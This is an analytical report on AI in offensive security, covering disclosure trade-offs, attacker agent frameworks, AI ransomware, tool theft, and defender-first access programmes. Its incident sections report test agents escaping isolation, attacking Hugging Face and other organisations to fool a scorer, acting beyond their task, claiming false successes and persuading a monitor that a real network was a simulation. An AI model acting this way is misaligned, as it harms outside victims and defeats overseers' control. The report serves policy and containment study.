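The case for disclosing software flaws openly is weaker than it seemed in 2020. Shevlane and Dafoe assumed that a patch fully removes a flaw, but tests by Heldt and colleagues have since called that into question. Attackers have also begun to read patches automatically.

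### How soon attackers get there alone

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, RAND, 2017) measured how often different people found the same software flaw, before AI did much of the searching. It examined more than 200 flaws from a private collection of zero-day exploits. In a year, outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection. On average, a flaw stayed out of public view for 6.9 years.

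Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris found a higher rate in *Taking Stock*. They looked for duplicate reports among more than 4,300 flaws in web browsers, Android and other widely used software, and found that between 15% and 20% had been discovered independently at least twice within a year.

The figures differ partly because the studies sampled different kinds of flaws. People who collect exploits want flaws that others will not find, while large numbers of researchers search browsers and phones for rewards. Neither study counts attackers who find a flaw and keep it secret. If the yearly rates applied evenly through the year, a flaw that a researcher kept secret for three months would have had a 1.5% chance of rediscovery at RAND's rate and about 5% at a rate of 20%. By these estimates, attackers would rarely have found a particular flaw by themselves during a normal disclosure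 period, so publishing its location gave them something they lacked.

The rediscovery rate has probably risen since then. Stenberg's detailed duplicate reports at curl suggest this, though he gives no figure. Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* reports Google's finding that zero-day exploits rose from an average of eight a month in 2025 to 22 in August 2026. Those exploits could all use entirely new flaws, so the increase is not direct evidence of rediscovery.

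When an attack requires a very capable model, attackers can copy it only when they can get such a model without restrictions. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that two leading open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Attackers also need hardware to run the model and must connect it to suitable tools, so the delay may be longer.

Others claim that cheap models can already do what Claude Mythos Preview did. After Anthropic announced that model in April 2026, the security company AISLE isolated the code containing flaws that Anthropic had publicised and gave it to cheaper models. All eight models, including one that used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time, detected one of Mythos Preview's best-known finds, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system.

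But AISLE had already done the searching when it chose the code, so its models started on the last row of the table above. A model that called every piece of code flawed would also have passed this test, yet it would be useless on a whole program. AISLE's result is therefore weak evidence that a cheap model could have found the flaw, but good evidence of how much knowing the location helps someone with a cheap model.

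### Attackers' own frameworks

In November, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a quarterly report on how attackers use AI, described a system called exploit_agent that carries out an attack without human approval. Google found it on a server its operator had left exposed. The software compares popular web applications before and after a patch to look for the flaw the patch removes, then writes an exploit and runs it. A Russian-language comment in its configuration called it a "pilot". Its operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

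The server also held data stolen from victims, but NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google does not establish that an exploit from exploit_agent was responsible for the theft. Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee went further in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, calling the system the first example Google had identified of attackers automating everything from finding a flaw to breaking into organisations. Without a confirmed victim of one of its exploits, the case is better evidence that attackers have built such a system than of how well it works.

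exploit_agent draws on defenders' published work in that it starts from their patches. Vendors cannot avoid this kind of demonstration, since they have to publish a patch to protect anyone. It is unclear whether its builder also took ideas from published research on AI agents.

Defenders may have little time to patch a flaw once it is disclosed. In August 2026, researchers had working exploits within a day of the disclosure of two flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers, Business Standard reports. Attackers then used AI to help build and test exploits and went after hundreds of organisations. The account does not show that they copied the researchers. If skilled people need only a day to write an exploit, a published one saves them at most about a day, though it gives much more help to someone who could never have written one.

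Other attackers have used tools that someone else published. A developer released ARTEX, an agent framework for authorised testing, in July 2026, and attackers had it by August, according to an FBI alert that Help Net Security describes. By late November, Microsoft had seen six groups linked to China and North Korea using it, Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* reports. Microsoft also found that ARTEX mainly combines existing attack techniques and adds no new ones.

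ARTEX's developer took the original down in October because of the abuse, but copies and modified versions are still spreading. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* reports that Censys, an internet-scanning company, found 1,465 machines with an ARTEX control panel open to the internet, though some may belong to legitimate testers. Check Point found that attackers could run large campaigns with ARTEX for a few hundred dollars, although its agents still failed often and reported successes they had not achieved.

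Some attackers modify published tools or build their own. Google tracked one who scanned organisations in Asia with a customised version of PentAGI, another open-source framework. It also found evidence that a Chinese group was building its own framework, probably for espionage. So far, though, most of the named cases involve published tools. Several of the groups are state-backed and, like APT41, used a free tool although they could surely have built one.

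### JadePuffer

The ransomware operation JadePuffer is a useful test of how much attackers gain from defenders' publications, because its agent left detailed records. According to ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'*, a person set up the infrastructure, found the first credentials and chose the victim, so Happe and colleagues go slightly too far in crediting a language model with the whole operation.

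*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes the attack that followed. Clark directs threat research at Sysdig, the security company that discovered it. The agent entered a server through a flaw in Langflow, a popular tool for building AI applications, then attacked a separate database server. It issued more than 600 distinct sets of commands. When a login failed, it worked out why and sent a correction 31 seconds later. It encrypted 1,342 configuration entries and left a ransom note, but it never saved the key, so the victim could not have recovered the entries by paying.

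Sysdig inferred from this speed, and from code comments explaining each action in ordinary language, that an AI agent was in control. The inference is reasonable, but no one outside the company has confirmed the account. The Decoder's *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation* notes that Sysdig sells products for detecting such attacks.

JadePuffer relied on public knowledge of flaws and used no new techniques. A patch for the Langflow flaw had been available since April 2025. On the database server, the agent tried a flaw from 2021 and a default security key that had been public since 2020. Sysdig could not see the agent's instructions or configuration, so it is unknown whether the operator used a published agent framework.

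*JadePuffer returns with ransomware built to target AI models and infrastructure* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the operator returned to the same Langflow server later in July with ENCFORGE, a new ransomware program aimed at AI models and training data. That suggests the operator could write new tools or get them from someone who did. But the break-in depended on a flaw that defenders had disclosed and patched more than a year before. The attacker learned where to look from that disclosure, which did not benefit people who had not installed the patch.

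### A shorter head start

If attackers would soon have discovered an attack anyway, a demonstration can bring it forward only a little. But the same speed leaves defenders less time to prepare after a private warning. A simple calculation shows both effects. Suppose defenders need *d* months to write a patch and get it to users. Attackers need *a* months to copy a public demonstration, or a longer time *T* to discover the attack alone. If the researcher warns only the defenders, the number of months in which attackers can strike before the patch arrives is

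$$\max(0,\ d-T)$$

and a public demonstration on the same day increases it to max(0, *d* − *a*). The table assumes that defenders need four months and that attackers can copy a demonstration in two weeks.

| Months attackers need alone | Months of danger after a private warning | Months of danger after a public demonstration | Added by the demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
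| 1 | 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

When attackers need a year, a private warning protects users completely and a public demonstration removes that protection. When they need a month, the demonstration adds only two weeks of danger, but a private warning also protects users much less. Defenders then gain more from patching faster than from keeping the attack secret. Saying nothing is worse than either in this example, because defenders would first learn of the flaw from an attack and users would be in danger for the full four months.

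The calculation assumes that all attackers are equally skilled. It also leaves out the pressure that publicity puts on vendors. Arora and colleagues found that this pressure makes vendors patch sooner. *T* also varies widely between attacks. For a flaw that a vendor has just patched, skilled attackers may need only a day. For an attack that requires the newest closed models, the UK AI Security Institute's estimate suggests several months, so a demonstration that revealed how to do it with a cheaper model could still do considerable harm.

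For an offensive agent, there may be no patch to wait for. A public demonstration of a better agent could therefore bring attacks forward by up to *T* − *a* months. An early private warning would give defenders time for only general precautions, such as installing old patches and closing off machines that do not need to be on the internet. Those precautions would have stopped JadePuffer at the Langflow server.

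## Can an attack tool do harm if it is never released?

A team that builds an attack tool can lose control of it without releasing it. Someone may steal the tool, or it may attack an outsider during testing. The best evidence on theft comes from conventional exploits and goes back years. The evidence on accidents is nearly all from 2026 and involves AI agents.

### The theft of EternalBlue

The US National Security Agency (NSA) developed EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Windows network file sharing. Former officials told the *Washington Post* in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. EternalBlue could take over a machine without any action by the user, which made it well suited to a worm.

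Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, reportedly after a warning from the NSA. On 14 April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. Two attacks followed:

| Attack | Began | Estimated damage |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, a ransomware worm | 12 May 2017 | Over 200,000 computers in about 150 countries; up to $4 billion |
| NotPetya, which posed as ransomware but destroyed data | 27 June 2017 | About $10 billion, according to the White House |

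WannaCry disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, and the British government later estimated the cost to the health service at £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide damage are rough, and EternalBlue did not cause all of it, because NotPetya also spread with stolen passwords and could reach patched machines.

The United States and Britain blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russian military intelligence for NotPetya. If they were right, state hackers used a tool that someone else had written, as APT41 did.

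The NSA's decision to keep the flaw secret did as much harm as its decision to build the exploit. If it had told Microsoft years earlier, far fewer machines would still have lacked the patch in 2017. A defender's exploits should lose most of their value to a thief within months, because a defender wants flaws repaired, while a spy agency needs its targets' flaws to stay open.

### The theft of FireEye's tools

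On 8 December 2020 the US security company FireEye announced that state-backed intruders had stolen the tools it used to red-team its customers. The same day, it published more than 300 rules for detecting the tools and a list of 16 known flaws for defenders to patch first. FireEye had seen no sign by then that the thieves were using the tools, and no attack on the scale of WannaCry followed.

FireEye's quick response probably helped, but it cannot explain the whole difference. Its tools contained no exploits for unknown flaws, and many were already public or close copies of public ones. The thieves also seem to have kept what they took, whereas the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. If FireEye's thieves had published the tools, the detection rules would have been tested much more severely. The company's most useful precaution was building, before the theft, a collection that did not depend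 on keeping flaws secret.

An automated attack tool can leave its makers with both kinds of material. A scaffold like ARTEMIS resembles FireEye's collection because it mostly combines known techniques. But the flaws an agent discovers, and the working exploits in its logs, resemble EternalBlue until someone patches the flaws. Heldt and colleagues held such material, because some of the flaws in their study were still unpatched when they ran their tests. They had reported those flaws privately, and in their paper they identify the software only by code letters and withhold the test inputs.

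Publishing detection rules, as FireEye did, would work less well against a stolen agent, because the rules recognise code that stays the same and an agent can write new commands for each target. Nobody can recall a stolen model, which is another reason to keep GPT-Red separate from OpenAI's products.

Someone may be able to misuse an unreleased tool without stealing a copy. In April 2026, days after Anthropic gave selected companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, it began investigating a report that an unauthorised group was using the model. Jungco (2026) reports in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* that the group was suspected of getting in through an outside vendor's systems. Unauthorised use is less serious than theft of the model itself because Anthropic can close an account, but each partner with access gives attackers another possible way in.

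### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Developers test how well a new model can attack software before deciding which safeguards it needs. For these tests they switch off their products' filters and monitoring, because otherwise they would measure the safeguards rather than the model. They rely on isolation to keep the attacks away from real targets.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in this way got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. They also downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report, and put some private evaluation data in a public dataset. On the way,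 they took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, and later they gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

OpenAI had not asked the agents to do any of this. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 had joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Many agents had been given tasks that were probably impossible. The agents understood that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical, and most of those active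 at the time joined in anyway, though OpenAI found some that refused. The attack did not improve the agents' results because they had misunderstood how the scorer worked.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they say they disclosed any other removal that was important to their conclusions. They did not check OpenAI's own account, which is the source of the figures for what the agents took.

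Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It disclosed the breach on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. Hugging Face's chief executive said he saw no malicious intent.

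Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent go online without permission. On 27 June, an alert led staff to the evaluation, and those on call advised that it could continue.

### The tests run by Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic found a fourth incident in a later search and disclosed it in a longer assessment.

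| Model under test | What it did to outsiders |
|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third-party systems in January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took credentials and user data from a company and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application |

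All four happened in tests built by Irregular, a company that evaluates models for several large developers. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic notified the first three organisations on 27 July and published its account three days later. The two it had been able to reach by then had not noticed the intrusions.

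In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months. The January incident went undetected for about seven months, until Anthropic found it in August. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found no other case as serious. But an intrusion that neither the developer nor the victim notices never enters the public record, so the known cases are a minimum.

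Meta had a similar accident. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all compromised outside organisations in tests with Irregular. The OpenAI incident must be separate from the Hugging Face attack, which started in OpenAI's own test environment. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that the company unintentionally left internet access open in a few tests, has fixed the problem and has taken steps to notify those affected.

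### What the developers changed

OpenAI shut down the research model and withdrew the evaluation. It cut its research systems' connections to the internet and extended automated monitoring of models' reasoning to training and tests in which its stronger models use tools. Staff must now pause any activity that triggers a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also paused some of its training, and its largest planned run was still on hold when it published its account on 26 August. It called the cost of the delay significant but gave no figure.

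Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the safeguards it added before resuming them, including stronger isolation and a program that blocks any attempt to leave the test, ends the run and alerts a person.

The accidents have given developers another reason to build automated attackers, which can find weaknesses in their test environments. OpenAI is developing agents that regularly try to defeat its isolation, and Anthropic now asks outside testers to have the model itself look for a way out before an evaluation begins. These attackers need containment too, and Anthropic recommends running its check without internet access, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.

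### Were these only faults in the tests?

People who favor building attack tools can reply that the incidents show careless testing and are weak evidence on whether to build the tools. The four Anthropic incidents support this reply fairly well, because the models got online through a connection that should not have existed, and Anthropic still believes proper isolation would have prevented all four.

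The reply works less well for OpenAI. OpenAI had deliberately isolated the agents, and they got past that barrier by finding previously unknown flaws. It could have responded faster, but it could not have removed those flaws by reviewing its settings. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported another case, in which testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and it took unauthorised actions there.

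The models' own conduct also mattered. In July Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developer intends. It changed its mind after a longer investigation found that Mythos 5 had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation despite good evidence that it was real. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model largely carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

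The internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, which seemed more reassuring. But when Anthropic replayed that run, the model continued the attack most of the time, so its stopping the first time may have been luck.

In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how far these figures apply outside a simulation. Even a 30% rate is too high for a developer to rely on the model's judgement if isolation fails.

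A better reply is that these were all general-purpose models, and a developer that skipped the tests would still have had models with the same abilities without knowing it. OpenAI also found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its products. The danger came from telling a capable model to attack while its safeguards were off. That is a reason not to run offensive agents carelessly, but it is hardly a reason to avoid an automated attacker that only writes prompts for another model in a simulation.

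However, anyone who runs an offensive agent has to contain it, and people make mistakes. The decision to build one should account for the harm those mistakes are likely to cause. Happe and colleagues compare dangerous security research with biology, where riskier work requires stricter containment, and suggest that a review board judge a new model before its makers publish it. Such a review might prevent a harmful release, but it would come too late to prevent accidents during testing.

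### What this means for smaller teams

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. Few AI safety teams have that many people in total. Anthropic later admitted that the effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders.

A small team also has less worth stealing. If it rents its model from a developer, a thief who breaks in will find no trained model to copy, and the developer's safeguards normally stay on. A team that downloads an open-weight model and removes its safeguards loses the protection they provide. Either way, the most valuable things to steal are probably the exploits and logs. The team can limit the damage by reporting each flaw promptly and deleting the exploit once it is no longer needed. It can also keep an up-to-date list of the flaws its tool uses so that, if the tool is stolen, it can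 warn defenders as quickly as FireEye did.

Several of the practices that Anthropic now asks of outside testers are cheap enough for a small team:

- Give the test no internet access, apart from the connection to the model itself, and check this before every evaluation.
- Make sure that each task has a solution, because agents with impossible tasks tend to look elsewhere.
- State which targets are allowed, and phrase limits as instructions. A model told not to use the internet has a rule to follow, whereas one told that it has no internet may take real systems for part of the exercise.
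- Monitor the run as it happens, and stop it when the agent goes beyond the permitted targets.

Live monitoring is the hardest of these to do by hand. Each run in Anthropic's four incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so people cannot watch thousands of them, though a small team can watch a handful, as Lin and colleagues did with ARTEMIS. Automated monitoring also needs care. Anthropic found that a monitor that reviewed the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it also accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. A simple rule that cuts off any run that contacts an outside address avoids this problem because it does not depend on the model's claims.

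A small team that runs few tests isn't necessarily safe, because one badly configured exercise could lead its agent to a real company on the first day. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but four of the six were attempts at the same faulty exercise.

Hiring a specialist firm does not remove the risk either. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls the Irregular cases a problem in the "evaluation supply chain", since one firm's error reached several developers. A team that hires such a firm still has to check for itself that the tests are isolated. If it can't do that or watch the runs, it should test on disconnected machines, using flaws that already have patches. The team will learn less about what the agent could do to a live network, but a thief would gain little from the results, and the agent could not reach anyone outside the test.

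## Does giving defenders access first solve the problem?

A developer that keeps an attack-capable model in-house has to guard it against theft and accidents, while one that sells it to everyone also equips attackers. Since April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have tried giving selected defenders access before the public. This defender-first access is meant to create a capability gap, a period in which defenders' tools can do more than attackers' tools.

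Coordinated disclosure used to provide a similar head start. It works if attackers don't already know about the flaw, the vendor can patch it before they find it, and users install the patch before attackers turn it into an exploit. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Oracle's Gambit* that AI agents weaken all three conditions. If so, how much time defenders get depends largely on when a developer releases its next model and to whom.

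Defender-first access builds on structured access, an idea Toby Shevlane set out in a 2022 paper. As Happe and colleagues summarise it, a developer should offer a dangerous capability through an interface it controls, where it can monitor, log and restrict use, instead of distributing copies. Defender-first access adds a decision about who may use the interface, and when. Grover's developers also chose its early users, but they sent those users copies of the model, which they could not take back.

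### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the first large programme of this kind on 7 April. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could search their own systems for flaws. It also promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public.

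On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards robust enough for a general release. About a week later, the South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) reported that Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with some safeguards, to the public after a nine-week wait. Either Anthropic finished the safeguards very quickly or it accepted weaker ones than it had wanted.

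Anthropic still sells both versions. Quick Online Tips' *What Is Claude Mythos?* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the releases current in November, are the same model. Fable passes sensitive requests about cybersecurity or biology to a weaker model, while Mythos answers more of them and is open only to vetted organisations.

In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which has three levels. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes them:

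| Level | Who may apply | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security teams, open-source maintainers, and researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Investigating break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised penetration tests and simulated attacks |
| Specialized Access | A small group that Anthropic reviews with the US government | Tests of power grids, flight systems, bank transfer networks and similar systems |

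Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten multi-stage attack challenges, five times each. For an unverified user, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access they interrupted 46, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model completed 34. The access level makes a large difference to what a user can do, at least when the user doesn't disguise the request. Happe and colleagues point out that developers' abuse reports describe people getting past such protections.

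### Daybreak

CyberScoop reports that OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, began with three levels of access in May. Since August it has had two. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes Daybreak Blue, which offered GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber safeguards, and Daybreak Red, which offered a specialised model for confirming exploits and more advanced research.

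OpenAI also works through intermediaries. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an arrangement in which security companies such as CrowdStrike and consultancies such as Accenture use the models on behalf of their customers, who never get direct access. A hospital can benefit without qualifying for the programme itself, but it has to hire one of these firms. In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). Mboizi (2026), in *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*, reports that OpenAI wants them to use it within six months.

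OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, the newest model in the programme, on 5 November (*GPT‑6 Cyber*). It trained the model to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within limits a researcher sets. A limited number of Daybreak Red customers got access first, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. A week later, Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026) described two new services. Red Team attacks a customer's web application and checks whether a patch stops the exploit, and Defense Factory traces flaws through the code and drafts fixes for engineers to review.

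Outsiders have checked some of the results. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* cites a review in which two European Union security bodies used AI models from several developers to examine 27 software projects. Maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws the review found and confirmed 95% of those.

### A race between patch and exploit

Neither programme can show how many attacks it prevented, because nobody knows what attackers would have done with the same models. Landolt and colleagues approach the question with a mathematical game:

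1. A laboratory has a new model and chooses a window of *W* rounds in which only the defender may use it. It can also release the model to both sides at once, or withhold it from both.
2. In each round, which stands for a week, each side attempts one step on one flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or wait for the patch and work backwards from it.
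3. Each attempt succeeds with a probability that depends on which model that side has. Shipping a finished patch always succeeds.
4. An attacker with a working exploit can use it every week. The damage falls as users install the patch, which takes nine weeks to reach everyone.
5. After 48 rounds, the laboratory adds up the results for the defender and subtracts a cost for each week of delay.

For a window of *W* rounds the laboratory's payoff is

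$$U(W) = u(W) - cW$$

where *u* is the defender's welfare, a negative number that consists mostly of the damage done, and *c* is the cost of holding the model back for another week. Landolt and colleagues compute how both sides would play against each possible window, then pick the window with the highest payoff.

When both sides always have the newest model, better models do not help the defender much. From GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's welfare barely changes, from −13.79 to −13.22. Giving the defender a head start does help. The best head start for Mythos Preview is 24 rounds, or about 168 days, which brings the frequency of attacks back down to 0.27 and improves the defender's welfare by 3.48.

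The success rates that Landolt and colleagues use show where this result comes from.

| Step | Chance per week with Claude Opus 4.6 | Chance per week with Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw (either side) | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Write an exploit | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Write a patch | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Test the patch | 0.29 | 0.37 |

A step that succeeds with probability *k* each week takes 1/*k* weeks on average. An attacker with Opus 4.6 therefore needs 1/0.22 + 1/0.14, or 11.7 weeks, to get a working exploit. A defender with the same model needs 1/0.22 + 1/0.24 + 1/0.29 weeks, plus one week to ship the patch, or 13.2 weeks in total. The figures in the next table are this report's calculations from the published rates, not figures given by Landolt and colleagues. They assume that both sides start looking for the same single flaw at the same time.

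| Who has which model | Attacker's average | Defender's average | Chance that the patch ships first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks | 38% |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | 25% |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks | 49% |

Sharing Mythos Preview with both sides saves the attacker 4.6 weeks and the defender only three, because the new model improved most at writing exploits. Giving it to the defender alone puts the defender ahead on average, but the times vary so much that the defender still ships first only about half the time (last column). Even when the defender ships first, just 11% of users install the patch in the week after release, while the attacker can start to study it.

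### Does the real world resemble the game?

The finding that a head start helps follows from how Landolt and colleagues set up the game, since a defender who gets better tools could hardly do worse than before against an attacker whose tools haven't changed. The game is more informative about equal access, because it shows how a longer list of tasks can cancel out the benefit of a better model. It also estimates how much a head start might help, but that estimate depends on the success rates.

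Those rates are estimates, not measurements. Landolt and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to play five experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and to estimate the rates from published test results. They then varied the estimates by as much as the five had disagreed. Giving defenders the model first remained the best choice in 80% to 95% of the trials, depending on the pair of models. But five roles played by one model probably share its mistakes, so these trials do little to test whether the panel as a whole was wrong.

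The timings in Landolt and colleagues' analysis are doubtful too. No step can take less than a week, and an attacker with Mythos Preview needs 3.4 weeks on average to turn a patch into an exploit. Yet they cite evidence that that step now takes hours, and the systems in DARPA's contest wrote patches in 45 minutes on average. If the technical steps take hours, most of the time a defender needs is spent getting users to install the patch, which AI models do little to speed up.

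The 168-day figure also depends on two choices. With one flaw in the game instead of two, the best window is 84 days. Because no public data show what delay costs a laboratory, Landolt and colleagues picked a cost that makes the best window neither zero nor endless. They say the game identifies a good strategy, not a precise duration.

Attackers in the game have no access to the new model until the window closes, but an unauthorised group was reportedly using Mythos Preview within days of its launch. The game also has only one laboratory, whereas Happe and colleagues report that OpenAI released GPT-5.5, with comparable abilities, in the same month. Even a laboratory with no close rival would have trouble preserving the defenders' head start for much longer than 24 weeks, because open-weight models trail by an estimated four to seven months. Once attackers can get an equivalent model elsewhere,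 further delay costs the laboratory money without protecting anyone.

Finally, the game has a single defender, who sees everything the attacker does. Landolt and colleagues note that this exaggerates the defender's strength. The game also leaves out that not all real defenders get access, and that the one who finds a flaw is often not the one who has to fix it.

### What defenders did with the head start

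In the game, writing and testing patches affect the defender's welfare most, but Glasswing's partners have made much faster progress at finding flaws than at either of these steps.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May 2026 reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic's model also found 6,202 flaws in open-source projects that it rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly at outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 91% were real and 62% deserved the rating. But only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers had a patch, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

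The Cloud Security Alliance counts flaws of every severity and finds 97 patched out of 1,596 reported, about 6%. It also says that less than 1% of all the flaws Glasswing found had a patch. The second figure is unfair because it compares 97 patches for open-source software with a total that includes flaws partners found in their own products. Mozilla, for example, fixed every Firefox flaw credited to the model.

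Anthropic said the number was low because most maintainers were still within the usual 90 days for writing a fix, some had probably patched flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded. The first reason has weakened since then. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, and Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 patches by October, about one for every 14 flaws. The true share of flaws fixed may be higher, because one patch can remove several flaws and only 33 organisations supplied figures. Many of the flaws are also minor.

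The security researcher Bruce Schneier raises a more basic objection in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do, and complains that Anthropic asks for trust instead of publishing details. If he is right, partners could have found the same flaws with a public model, and there was no capability gap to protect. The UK AI Security Institute's tests count against his claim, since Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. But those tests measure the ability to carry out an intrusion, not the ability to find flaws in a large program. Schneier's complaint about secrecy is harder to answer, because most of the evidence for Glasswing's results comes from Anthropic and its partners.

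Anthropic and OpenAI now spend more on fixing software flaws. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in credits for groups that patch open-source software or automate parts of that work. OpenAI runs Patch the Planet with the security firm Trail of Bits to help open-source projects fix the flaws found in their code. Companies that repair their own code need less of this help. In the first three weeks of Anthropic's scanning service, Claude Security, they used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws with a publicly available model.

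### Who counts as a defender?

Anthropic chose its partners by how much damage an attack on their software could do. It estimates that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to allocate scarce access, but it favours organisations that already have large security teams. Daniel Stenberg of curl, who was not among the partners, says in KIOS's *How AI is getting better at finding security holes* that many projects the internet depends on were left out. In June, curl joined more than 30 projects in a similar programme, Patch the Planet, ITPro reports.

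People who never get access still benefit when Microsoft or Apple fixes a flaw in a product they use. Giving only some defenders access is a bigger problem for software and networks that organisations have to maintain themselves. Cullen, a researcher at the University of Melbourne, expects large organisations to stay fairly safe while smaller ones lack the tools and staff to install so many updates.

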